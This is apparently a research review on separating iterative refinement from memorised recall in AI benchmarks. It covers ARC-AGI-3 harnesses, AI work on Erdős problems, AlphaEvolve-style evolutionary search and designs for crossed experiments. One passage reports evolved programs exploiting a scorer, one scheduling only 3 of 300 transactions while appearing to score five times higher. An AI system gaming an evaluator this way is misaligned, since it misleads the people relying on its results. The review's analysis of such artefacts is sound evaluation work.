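The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to recreate a pattern shown in the corner. Refinement here means revising a theory of the rules after seeing what each action does.

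The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. For each level it completes, it gets

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%, where a is its number of actions and h is a human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. It ranked those who completed the level by their number of actions and took a player slightly below the middle, such as the third of four. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

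An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. If it completes only the first three levels, again with twice as many actions, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25%, or 10%.

Blind guessing therefore scores very little. The foundation also stops an agent on any level after five times the median human number of actions, and it aims to reject levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some introductory ones. But reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that has written a game's rules as a program can try a hundred plans in that program without lowering its score, then play only the best one in the game.

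The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one, not that an ordinary player would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs from May 2026 to see why these two newer models did no better. The models repeatedly mistook new games for existing ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. GPT-5.5 played a game about combinations of keys as if it were Breakout. In these runs, material from training lowered the score because the agent wasted actions testing the rules of the wrong game.

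Feedback could mislead the models too. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, but with a false idea of what clicking did. The win seemed to confirm that idea, and the model never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule. When a game reports only that a level is complete, the player can't tell from that whether it won for the wrong reason.

GPT-5.5 had a different problem. It sometimes described the right rule and then moved on to other theories instead of acting on it. ARC Prize attributed this to the model's difficulty condensing what it had observed. An OpenAI experiment two months later suggests that the harness may have been part of the cause.

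### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) looks at the runs of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

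OpenAI kept the reasoning from one turn to the next and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had previously got past the first.

Since the score combines progress and efficiency, a threefold rise doesn't mean the agent completed three times as many levels. An agent that completed every level in both conditions would show the same rise if it cut its actions from 2.7 times the human number to 1.6 times. OpenAI also published only a combined result for the two settings, so we don't know how much each contributed.

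The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores don't seem comparable, because OpenAI used the public games, whereas the foundation's official scores come from different, harder games. With the foundation's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official ones.

### The standard and adapted setups

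The foundation later published results for two setups. In its standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The adapted setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compacts long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and up to 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal gives figures for two newer models. The next table compares these results with OpenAI's own.

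| Model | Games | Standard | Adapted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort | Semi-private | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

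The effect of reasoning effort fits OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort. With the adapter, it was above 98% at each of these settings. Thinking harder on each turn can presumably make up for some of the earlier reasoning a model has lost, so extra effort should help less when the model still has its plans.

Extra spending can't explain these gains, although it might explain those from Poetiq's harness. At maximum effort, the GPT-6 Astra run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $17,000 with the adapter. The model also didn't get its score by trying everything, since it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

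The setup also affects how models compare. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard setup but by only 2.5 on the adapted one, where scores close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads both models on the standard setup, with 81.2%, but it may be better at learning new games or may just write better notes to itself.

### Memory, or the designers' knowledge?

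OpenAI argues that the model should have had these settings all along, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and Codex use the same settings for every kind of task. Neither setting contains any information about ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI is right, the standard harness measures how well a model performs after losing its earlier reasoning, a situation that users of these products would rarely encounter.

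The ARC Prize Foundation worries that a harness can contain the intelligence of the people who built it. As an extreme example, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation also argues that a future general AI should need no special help with a new task, just as the foundation's human testers needed none. It adds that a common harness makes models easier to compare.

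*ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses with access to only three of the public games. The foundation then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. With one of them, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on the game BP35. The paper concludes that such harnesses don't carry over from seen to unseen games.

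The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the designers' targets. If both were therefore unfamiliar, the harness carried over almost perfectly to one and failed completely on the other. It seems to have contained a strategy that suits some games and not others, so a few successes are still not a good basis for judging a harness.

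The two sides have since moved closer together. In response to OpenAI's results, Chollet said that a harness is unacceptable if it was made for the benchmark or has knowledge of the benchmark's format built in. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, even if they differ between companies, as long as reports state the settings and the cost. The adapter is legitimate under this rule, and much of the remaining dispute is about harnesses that prescribe how to play.

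Schema, a harness of this kind, has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Suppose the program moves a block one cell to the right when the agent presses a key, but in the real game the block slides until it hits a wall. The mismatch shows which rule is wrong. Once the agent corrects that rule, it can use the program to plan without using up actions in the real game.

Schema writes down a theory and tests its predictions, which is about as general as a method can be, but it also assumes that a short program can capture the rules. That assumption suits small turn-based games and would be of little use in answering customers' letters, for example. A designer who knows ARC-AGI-3 knows in advance that the assumption holds there. It's hard to say whether building it in counts as using knowledge of the benchmark or just as choosing a sensible tool.

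There are signs that models no longer need this help. GPT-6 Astra turned game mechanics into logical rules by itself and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of a game. The best agents likewise started writing generators for Brainfuck without being told to. The company Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with an agent in which a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, writes its own code during play. According to ARC Prize, the team found that handmade tools reduced performance and that letting the model improvise worked better.

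Complete memory may also be enough to achieve most of what a specialised harness does. Strands Agents, which makes a general kit for building agents, reports scoring 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that keeps the game's history in a file and retrieves the relevant parts. It cites research in which this approach matched the scores of Schema and another specialised harness, WorldModeler, while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. That suggests the specialised parts weren't essential. But the company is promoting its own product, and harnesses that all score near 100% may still differ on harder games.

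### Comparisons that can separate the two

Results on the public games can't show whether a harness generalises, because anyone can study those games while building it. Kai (2026), in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, reports that a general-purpose loop won 18 of the 25 public games, and mentions another project that scored 96.2% on them with plain Claude Code. Both scores could have benefited from the designers having seen the games, even without any cheating.

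The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them doesn't show that a harness is tuned to the public games. A better measure is how much the harness improves on a plain setup with the same model, calculated separately for each set. A harness that depends on knowledge of the public games should help much less on the private ones. If it helps about equally on both, the improvement probably comes from something more general, though scores near zero or the maximum can distort the comparison.

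The GPT-6 Astra results are the most informative here. The adapter added 36 to 60 points on games that its designers could not simply study in public. Some semi-private games may have leaked to companies through earlier tests, but the model had the same training in both setups, so a leak alone wouldn't explain why the adapter raised its score so much. This is strong evidence that the model could already learn the games and that the standard harness was limiting its score.

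Tests on unrelated tasks can show whether a harness generalises more widely. In *Continual Harness*, Karten used a harness that starts without prepared tools or game-specific instructions and improves itself as it plays. In Pokémon Red and Emerald, it reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a harness made by hand. Karten then moved it to the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If one unchanged harness helped in Pokémon, ARC-AGI-3 and, say, software repair, knowledge of ARC couldn't be the main reason. Pokémon results are weaker evidence against recall, because a model's training data will include a great deal about the games.

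None of these comparisons can detect knowledge of the benchmark in the model's weights. Without an adapter, OpenAI's leading models scored 0.2% in March and 70.3% in November. The foundation's standard harness changed somewhat over those months, but most of the rise must come from the models. They may have become better at learning unfamiliar games in general. Their developers could also have trained them on many similar games, as some teams did with artificial ARC puzzles, and testing on private games can't rule that out.

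Testing the same models on a format that appeared after their training would help to tell these explanations apart. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Because those tasks will also be harder in other ways, a low score wouldn't show that the earlier gains came from practice. New games that are as easy for people as ARC-AGI-3's, but have a different screen, controls and kinds of rules, would be a more direct test.

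## What do solutions to open problems show about refinement and recall?

An open problem is a question that nobody is known to have answered. Open problems seem to be the cleanest test for recall, because a model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist. There is also no answer to keep secret, as there is with new puzzles and programming tasks. However, a problem may be called open only because nobody has noticed an existing solution.

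This has happened many times with the problems of Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left many unsolved questions in his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that nobody had marked as solved.

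### Thirteen answers to 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language and has its own verifier, which rated 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 wrong. Of the 63 correct answers, 13 solved the problem Erdős had meant to pose. The other 50 solved a different problem, because the published wording was faulty or the agent had misread a technical term.

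| What the team concluded | Erdős problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| The agent found the first known solution to one part | 654, 935, 1040 | 3 |
| The agent worked out a solution, but an earlier one existed | 397, 659, 1089 | 3 |
| The agent found that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

Sorting the answers into these groups took longer than checking the proofs. After the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts, the number of new solutions fell from nine to five. When they found an earlier solution that the agent had not cited, they read the log of the agent's reasoning to see whether the agent had taken its answer from that solution. For problem 659, for example, they found that the agent had not opened a 2014 blog post with nearly the same result.

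A log can show that the agent looked up a solution during the run, but not that the model learned it in training. Feng and colleagues call reproducing a solution learned in training "subconscious plagiarism" and think it very likely happened with problem 1089. A 1981 paper answers that problem in a passing remark. The agent never opened that paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the paper's 1983 sequel.

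Problem 397 is harder to judge. It asks whether only finitely many equations of a certain kind exist, and one example is

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49)

where C(a, b) again counts the ways to choose b things from a. Aletheia found a short recipe that produces infinitely many such equations. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a theorem prover, later found the same recipe. The problem then turned out to be nearly identical to one from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. As with Claude's identical patches for two small Django bugs, the matching answers could come from memory or simply from an easy problem.

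If an AI agent solves a supposedly open problem, that is a reason to doubt the problem was open, since problems that are easy for an agent were probably easy for people too. Suppose that 5% of the 700 problems have an overlooked solution. If the agent answers 20% of those and 1% of the rest, it will answer about seven of each kind, so about half of its successes will be old results. In the real study, 8 of the 13 successes were old results. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include answers found by searching the literature, and nobody knows how many of the 700 problems were open.

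The five new solutions also relied on familiar material. The solution to problem 652 follows directly from a theorem published in 1998. Problem 1051 is the best candidate for a new argument, because the team could not trace the agent's proof to any particular human proof, though it uses classical ideas. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly reports that some of the Erdős problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January already had published solutions, and that others were minor and yielded to known methods. An agent that solves a truly open problem cannot have recalled the exact answer, but it may have recalled the methods used to reach it.

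### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on open problems where software can score a candidate answer. One of them is to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe this loop:

1. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. For the circles, the evaluator checks that they fit and adds up the radii.
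2. The system picks a program to improve from a database of earlier ones, plus a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background material from the user.
4. A language model proposes a change to the program.
5. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
6. The program and its score go into the database. Later rounds favour programs with high scores, but the database also keeps varied ones so that the search doesn't settle on a single idea.

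This is refinement of many drafts. Similarly, GPT-4's repairs worked best when the model repaired many different programs instead of the same few.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve usually evolves a program that searches for arrangements of circles, rather than one that writes down an arrangement directly. The search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of candidates, so the results are partly due to ordinary numerical search.

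AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this type, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, the system improved on the best known answer in about 20% of cases and matched it in about 75%. The improvements can't be copies, since they beat every published answer, but the matches are weaker evidence against recall because those answers were already public.

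### What happens when parts are removed

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations of AlphaEvolve, removing parts of the system to test what each contributes. They did this on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central one without overlapping. In the most relevant ablation, the model received the same starting program every time instead of improved versions of it, which comes close to blind resampling. Other ablations included removing the background material and using only a small model. Each version had three runs, and the full system did best on both tasks.

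Building on earlier programs helped, but the evidence comes from two tasks on which the developers already knew the system worked well.

Georgiev and colleagues give more detail for a problem about autocorrelation, which measures how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. They ran 100 experiments with 2 parallel threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. With more threads, the system beat the published record sooner but used more model calls in total. A few long chains of improvements therefore needed fewer calls than many short ones, which suggests that refinement added something beyond extra attempts. But the results were noisy, and the threads shared their best constructions.

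They also ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less, so it could beat the record for a few dollars. Extra attempts made up for the weaker model on this problem, but not on a harder one about objects called Nikodym sets, where it never found the most elaborate constructions.

### Evolution against simple sampling

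Two studies from 2026 compare evolutionary search with much simpler methods at equal cost. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 per method on each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. They used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, because AlphaEvolve is not public. Blind resampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs without favouring the best, did at least as well on six.

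Of the two simple methods, the one that sees earlier programs did better on four problems, worse on two and the same on three. Seeing earlier programs therefore gave a slight advantage at most, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

Human input to the search made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle arrangement in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower scores are better, every method reached 0.3521, compared with the earlier record of 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as the original search had made.

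Tests with small budgets may also understate the value of a long search. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the kissing number record from 592 balls to 593. With a $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap doesn't show that evolution caused the better result. The models in the $20 runs evidently could not just reproduce the published arrangement of 592 balls.

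*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens as a blind sample. Studies that compare equal numbers of programs therefore give evolution many more tokens. The table shows how far evolution led blind resampling at equal numbers of programs and at equal numbers of tokens.

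| Task | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling work for language models | 0% | 0% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how researchers count. But matching the number of tokens used reduced its average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing programs that exploited the scorer had a much larger effect on one task, transaction scheduling. The best evolved program there seemed to score five times as high as blind resampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, evolution's lead on the task was 2%.

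A lead of a few percent can also matter more than it seems. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%. A larger budget might also have widened the gap, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, whereas blind resampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks.

The triangle task gives the clearest evidence for refinement. All three evolutionary systems kept a large lead on it at equal cost. In the study by Gideoni and colleagues, both methods that showed the model earlier programs also beat blind resampling on a similar triangle problem.

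Some of the later refinement may not need a language model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took a single program from the middle of a run and tuned its numerical settings with a standard optimisation method. On mathematical tasks, the tuned program often matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

### Solved in autumn 2026

Recent successes go beyond better numerical records. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Of the results, 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9% of them.

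*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average compute used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The model therefore solved many open problems without a large population of competing programs. It could still have tried, checked and dropped many ideas within those three hours. OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much revision the others needed.

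In November, AI helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

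Claude can't have recalled this proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had searched for one for more than 160 years. The answer to a minor Erdős question, by contrast, can sit unnoticed in an old paper. Solving a famous problem is therefore better evidence against recall than solving an obscure one.

It is much less clear what produced the proof. Nobody could plausibly write 17 million lines of valid Lean without running the checker along the way, so feedback almost certainly helped with the formal version. But we can't tell from the finished proof whether the decisive idea came from many rounds of revision, one lucky attempt among many, or a model that was better than its predecessors, or whether Alpöge's guidance was essential.

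### Varying one thing at a time

To separate these explanations, researchers have to attempt the same open problem repeatedly and change one condition at a time. *h1* (2026) does this with a system that proves theorems in Lean. It varies the maximum length of each attempt and the number of attempts on a handful of Erdős problems. It also compares three models on six problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt and 9 to 16 attempts per model. Longer attempts give the system more time for refinement, more attempts test the effect of sampling, and changing the model shows what a stronger one adds.

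Failures in such experiments need a close look. On Erdős problem 125, all 16 attempts ended because the Lean software timed out, so the zero score is little evidence of the model's mathematical ability.

Open problems also stop being usable as test items for newer models, because an ablation needs models whose training cutoff is before the solution was published. Gideoni and colleagues met this condition by using Gemini 2.5 models, whose January 2025 cutoff was several months before AlphaEvolve's results were published.

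## How can one experiment measure refinement and recall together?

Researchers can use a crossed design, which varies both feedback and the familiarity of the material on the same tasks. Varying one at a time shows what each adds, but not whether one can replace the other. An agent that can run its code may have less need to remember the answer, or it may need to remember a good deal before it can use the feedback at all.

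Each task needs a familiar version, which the model may have seen in training, and an unfamiliar version, which has the same solution in a form the model has not seen, such as a disguised repository. The model works on each version in three ways: one-shot, with k blind attempts, and with k attempts using execution feedback. The six scores below are invented, with k = 8.

| Version | One-shot | Blind attempts | Attempts with feedback | Feedback gain |
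|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Unfamiliar | 30% | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Recall premium | 30 points | 32 points | 18 points | |

The recall premium is the familiar score minus the unfamiliar score in the same column. The feedback gain is the score with feedback minus the score with blind attempts in the same row. The interaction is the difference between the two feedback gains, here 24 − 10 = 14 points.

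In this example, the recall premium falls from 30 points one-shot to 18 with feedback. Extra attempts alone add 10 points on familiar tasks and 8 on unfamiliar ones. Without the blind column, those points would be credited to feedback, which would seem to add 20 points on familiar tasks and 32 on unfamiliar ones.

The recall premium measures recall only if the unfamiliar version of a task is no harder than the original for a model that has memorised neither. Chen and colleagues checked this by disguising tasks newer than the model. Researchers running a crossed experiment should use the same control and subtract any premium that appears on the new tasks.

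### What each pattern would mean

If the interaction is close to zero, feedback adds about the same amount to the score whether or not the model can recall the material. Contamination would then inflate one-shot scores and agents' scores by similar amounts.

A positive interaction, as in the example, suggests that feedback partly replaces memory. The agent searches and runs code to find what it would otherwise have remembered. If so, contamination would distort one-shot scores more than agents' scores.

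A negative interaction would mean feedback helps more on familiar tasks. The model may need prior exposure to a codebase to make use of its error messages. Or a function name in the message may trigger recall of the published fix, so some of the apparent refinement is really recall. The six scores can't separate these explanations, so researchers would have to read the transcripts of the runs.

### How a score ceiling can imitate an interaction

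The invented result could also arise if feedback worked about equally well on both versions. After the blind attempts, 30% of the familiar tasks and 62% of the unfamiliar ones remain unsolved, so feedback could add about twice as many points on the unfamiliar version. It adds 10 of a possible 30 points (33%) on the familiar version and 24 of a possible 62 (39%) on the unfamiliar one. If it had added exactly a third of the possible points on both, the gains would have been 10 and about 21 points, and the interaction would still have been about 11 points.

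Faulty tests lower the ceiling further. If a fifth of the tasks have tests that reject every reasonable solution, an agent without recall can't score above 80%. The feedback gain on familiar tasks then can't exceed 10 points, however useful the feedback is.

The result is different again when measured in odds. Feedback multiplies the odds of success by 1.7 on familiar tasks (from 70:30 to 80:20) and by 2.7 on unfamiliar ones (from 38:62 to 62:38). An interaction that appears in percentage points, in the share of unsolved tasks and in odds is much more convincing than one that appears only in percentage points.

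*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) shows a ceiling effect. Only programs that failed the visible tests received feedback. In one condition, 252 of 465 programs failed, and feedback repaired 80 of them. In another, the first programs were better, so only 47 of 330 failed, and feedback repaired 18. The gain across all programs was 17 points in the first condition and 5 in the second, but feedback repaired 32% and 38% of the programs that received it.

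Comparisons between programming languages have the same problem. In *PROBE* (2026), compiler messages helped most in Rust, where the models' first programs were weakest and had especially many compilation errors. Rust may be less familiar to the models than Python, but their first Rust programs also had more easy mistakes to fix.

Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks on which all six scores are likely to fall between about 20% and 80%. They should use separate pilot runs to choose the tasks, because a model that fails a task through bad luck will seem to improve on its next attempt. They can also compare groups of familiar and unfamiliar tasks that have the same blind score. If feedback still adds more on the unfamiliar group, the ceiling is not the explanation, though the two groups then contain different tasks, which may differ in other ways.

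### Running the comparison fairly

Blind attempts and attempts with feedback should have the same token budget, including tokens for reasoning and for rereading earlier programs. The original and disguised versions should also have the same budget. Agents need more actions in disguised repositories, so a tight budget would enlarge the recall premium and a generous one might hide it. Researchers should therefore report scores at several budgets.

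Visible tests can provide feedback and decide which draft the agent submits, with the same selection rule applied to blind attempts. Hidden tests should then score the submitted draft once. Network access would especially distort the recall premium. An agent that searches for Django's `QuerySet` may find the published fix, which would then appear in the results as recall, while a search for the invented name `LedgerSuite` will find nothing.

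The experiment also needs to account for differences in first drafts. Verma started all the retry conditions from the same first program, so a lucky start could not explain differences between the conditions. But the first drafts will differ between the familiar and unfamiliar versions. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that when two agents revise different first patches, the difference in their gains is not a matched measure of skill at using feedback. With a disguise that translates names in both directions, researchers could avoid this problem by giving the model the same failed patch in both versions.

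Researchers should also state in advance which interaction they expect. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) did this in an experiment that crossed relevant and mismatched feedback with small and large edits. The predicted interaction did not appear in either model. A team that chose its hypothesis after seeing the results could probably have found something to report among so many possible comparisons.

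### Paired results and McNemar's test

Because each task appears in every condition, researchers can see which tasks change from failure to success. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis over comparing two average scores. McNemar's test is a simple version for success-or-failure results. The next table shows invented results for 50 tasks.

| | Blind attempts succeed | Blind attempts fail |
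|---|---|---|
| Feedback succeeds | 24 | 9 |
| Feedback fails | 3 | 14 |

Feedback solves 33 tasks (66%) and blind attempts solve 27 (54%). The test ignores the 38 tasks with the same result in both conditions, because they don't favour either. If feedback made no difference, each of the other 12 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 is

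p = 2 × [C(12, 9) + C(12, 10) + C(12, 11) + C(12, 12)] / 2¹² = 2 × 299 / 4,096 = 0.15

So a lead of 12 points on 50 tasks could easily be luck. A split of 10 to 2 would give p = 0.04.

The number of tasks an experiment needs depends on how often the two conditions give different results. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold, it is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

where d is the share of tasks with different results and δ is the difference in scores. For a difference of 5 points, δ is 0.05.

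| Tasks with different results | Tasks needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 30% | about 940 |

If the two conditions used separate sets of tasks, each set would need about 1,470 tasks to reliably detect a difference between scores of 60% and 65%. Pairing therefore requires far fewer tasks, but many benchmarks are still too small. If a fifth of the tasks give different results in the two conditions, an experiment with 80 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Verma considered even the 164 problems of HumanEval+ too few, because the models failed only 32 to 75 of them on the first attempt and a retry can change the result only on those.

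An interaction is harder to detect because it combines two differences, each with its own noise. If a fifth of the tasks give different results in each version and the two differences are unrelated, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 1,260 tasks. With 500 tasks, researchers could reliably detect only interactions of about 8 points or more.

The experiment is affordable for short programs. The first blind attempt also serves as the one-shot result and as the first draft for the feedback condition, so with k = 8 each version of a task needs at most 15 programs, or about 38,000 for 1,260 tasks in two versions. Few researchers could afford that many attempts if each one required an agent to work in a repository for an hour.

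Several full runs reduce the noise from the model's random choices, but they don't replace additional tasks. Five runs on 100 tasks give less information than one run on 500 different tasks, because results on the same task tend to agree. For data of this kind, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions. In a crossed experiment, this would mean drawing tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all the results for each drawn task together, and recalculating the interaction. The spread of the recalculated values over thousands of draws shows how uncertain the estimate is.

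Many evaluations understate this uncertainty. The same paper cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

### Disguised Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) includes an early test of recall in agents that refine their work. The benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. An agent wins a medal if its result would have placed it high enough among the human contestants. The researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to remove the competition's name, mentions of Kaggle and inessential text.

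GPT-4o ran in a harness that kept asking it to improve its solution for up to 24 hours. It won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones, so the recall premium with feedback was 0.1 points. The two scores have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, which give the premium a standard error of about 1.2 points. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a true premium of 2 points, which would be almost a quarter of the medals.

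The researchers also found no link between the agent's performance and how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with the competition pages and popular discussion posts. But the disguise changed only the descriptions, so the model may still have recognised a competition from its data. In disguised repositories, renaming the code had a large effect, while rewording the issue had little.

MLE-bench also allows a rough comparison of refinement with starting again, but only on the original descriptions. Extending a run from 24 to 100 hours raised GPT-4o's medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. With six separate 24-hour runs, it won a medal at least once in 17.0% of competitions. Each additional run adds no more than the one before, so four runs, which take about as long as the extended one, must reach at least 13.7%. Starting again looks better, but the official grader selected the best of the separate runs,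 whereas GPT-4o had to choose its own submission in the long run.

### Random feedback

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 models by reinforcement learning to use execution feedback on contest problems. The table gives success rates on test problems, with up to three programs allowed per problem.

| Model | Three blind attempts | Three attempts with feedback | Feedback gain |
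|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% | −1.3 points |
| 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% | 6.3 |
| 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% | 1.2 |
| 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% | 9.8 |

To check whether the trained models used the content of the feedback, the researchers replaced it at test time with feedback on a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The loop still stopped when a program passed the real visible tests. The models repaired far fewer programs than with real feedback, and the gap in success rate widened as the limit on attempts rose. So these models used the content, unlike the small untrained models in Verma's placebo experiment. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly, which suggests that without useful feedback the models kept trying varied programs and sometimes found a correct one.

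In a separate experiment, the researchers withheld feedback during training, and the 8B model scored 10.9% instead of 16.0%. This model also had to write three programs every time, even if an earlier one had passed the visible tests, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole difference.

Random feedback would be a useful fourth column in the crossed design, because it separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of seeing an old program. But Gehring and colleagues had no unfamiliar version of their problems, so their results don't measure recall.

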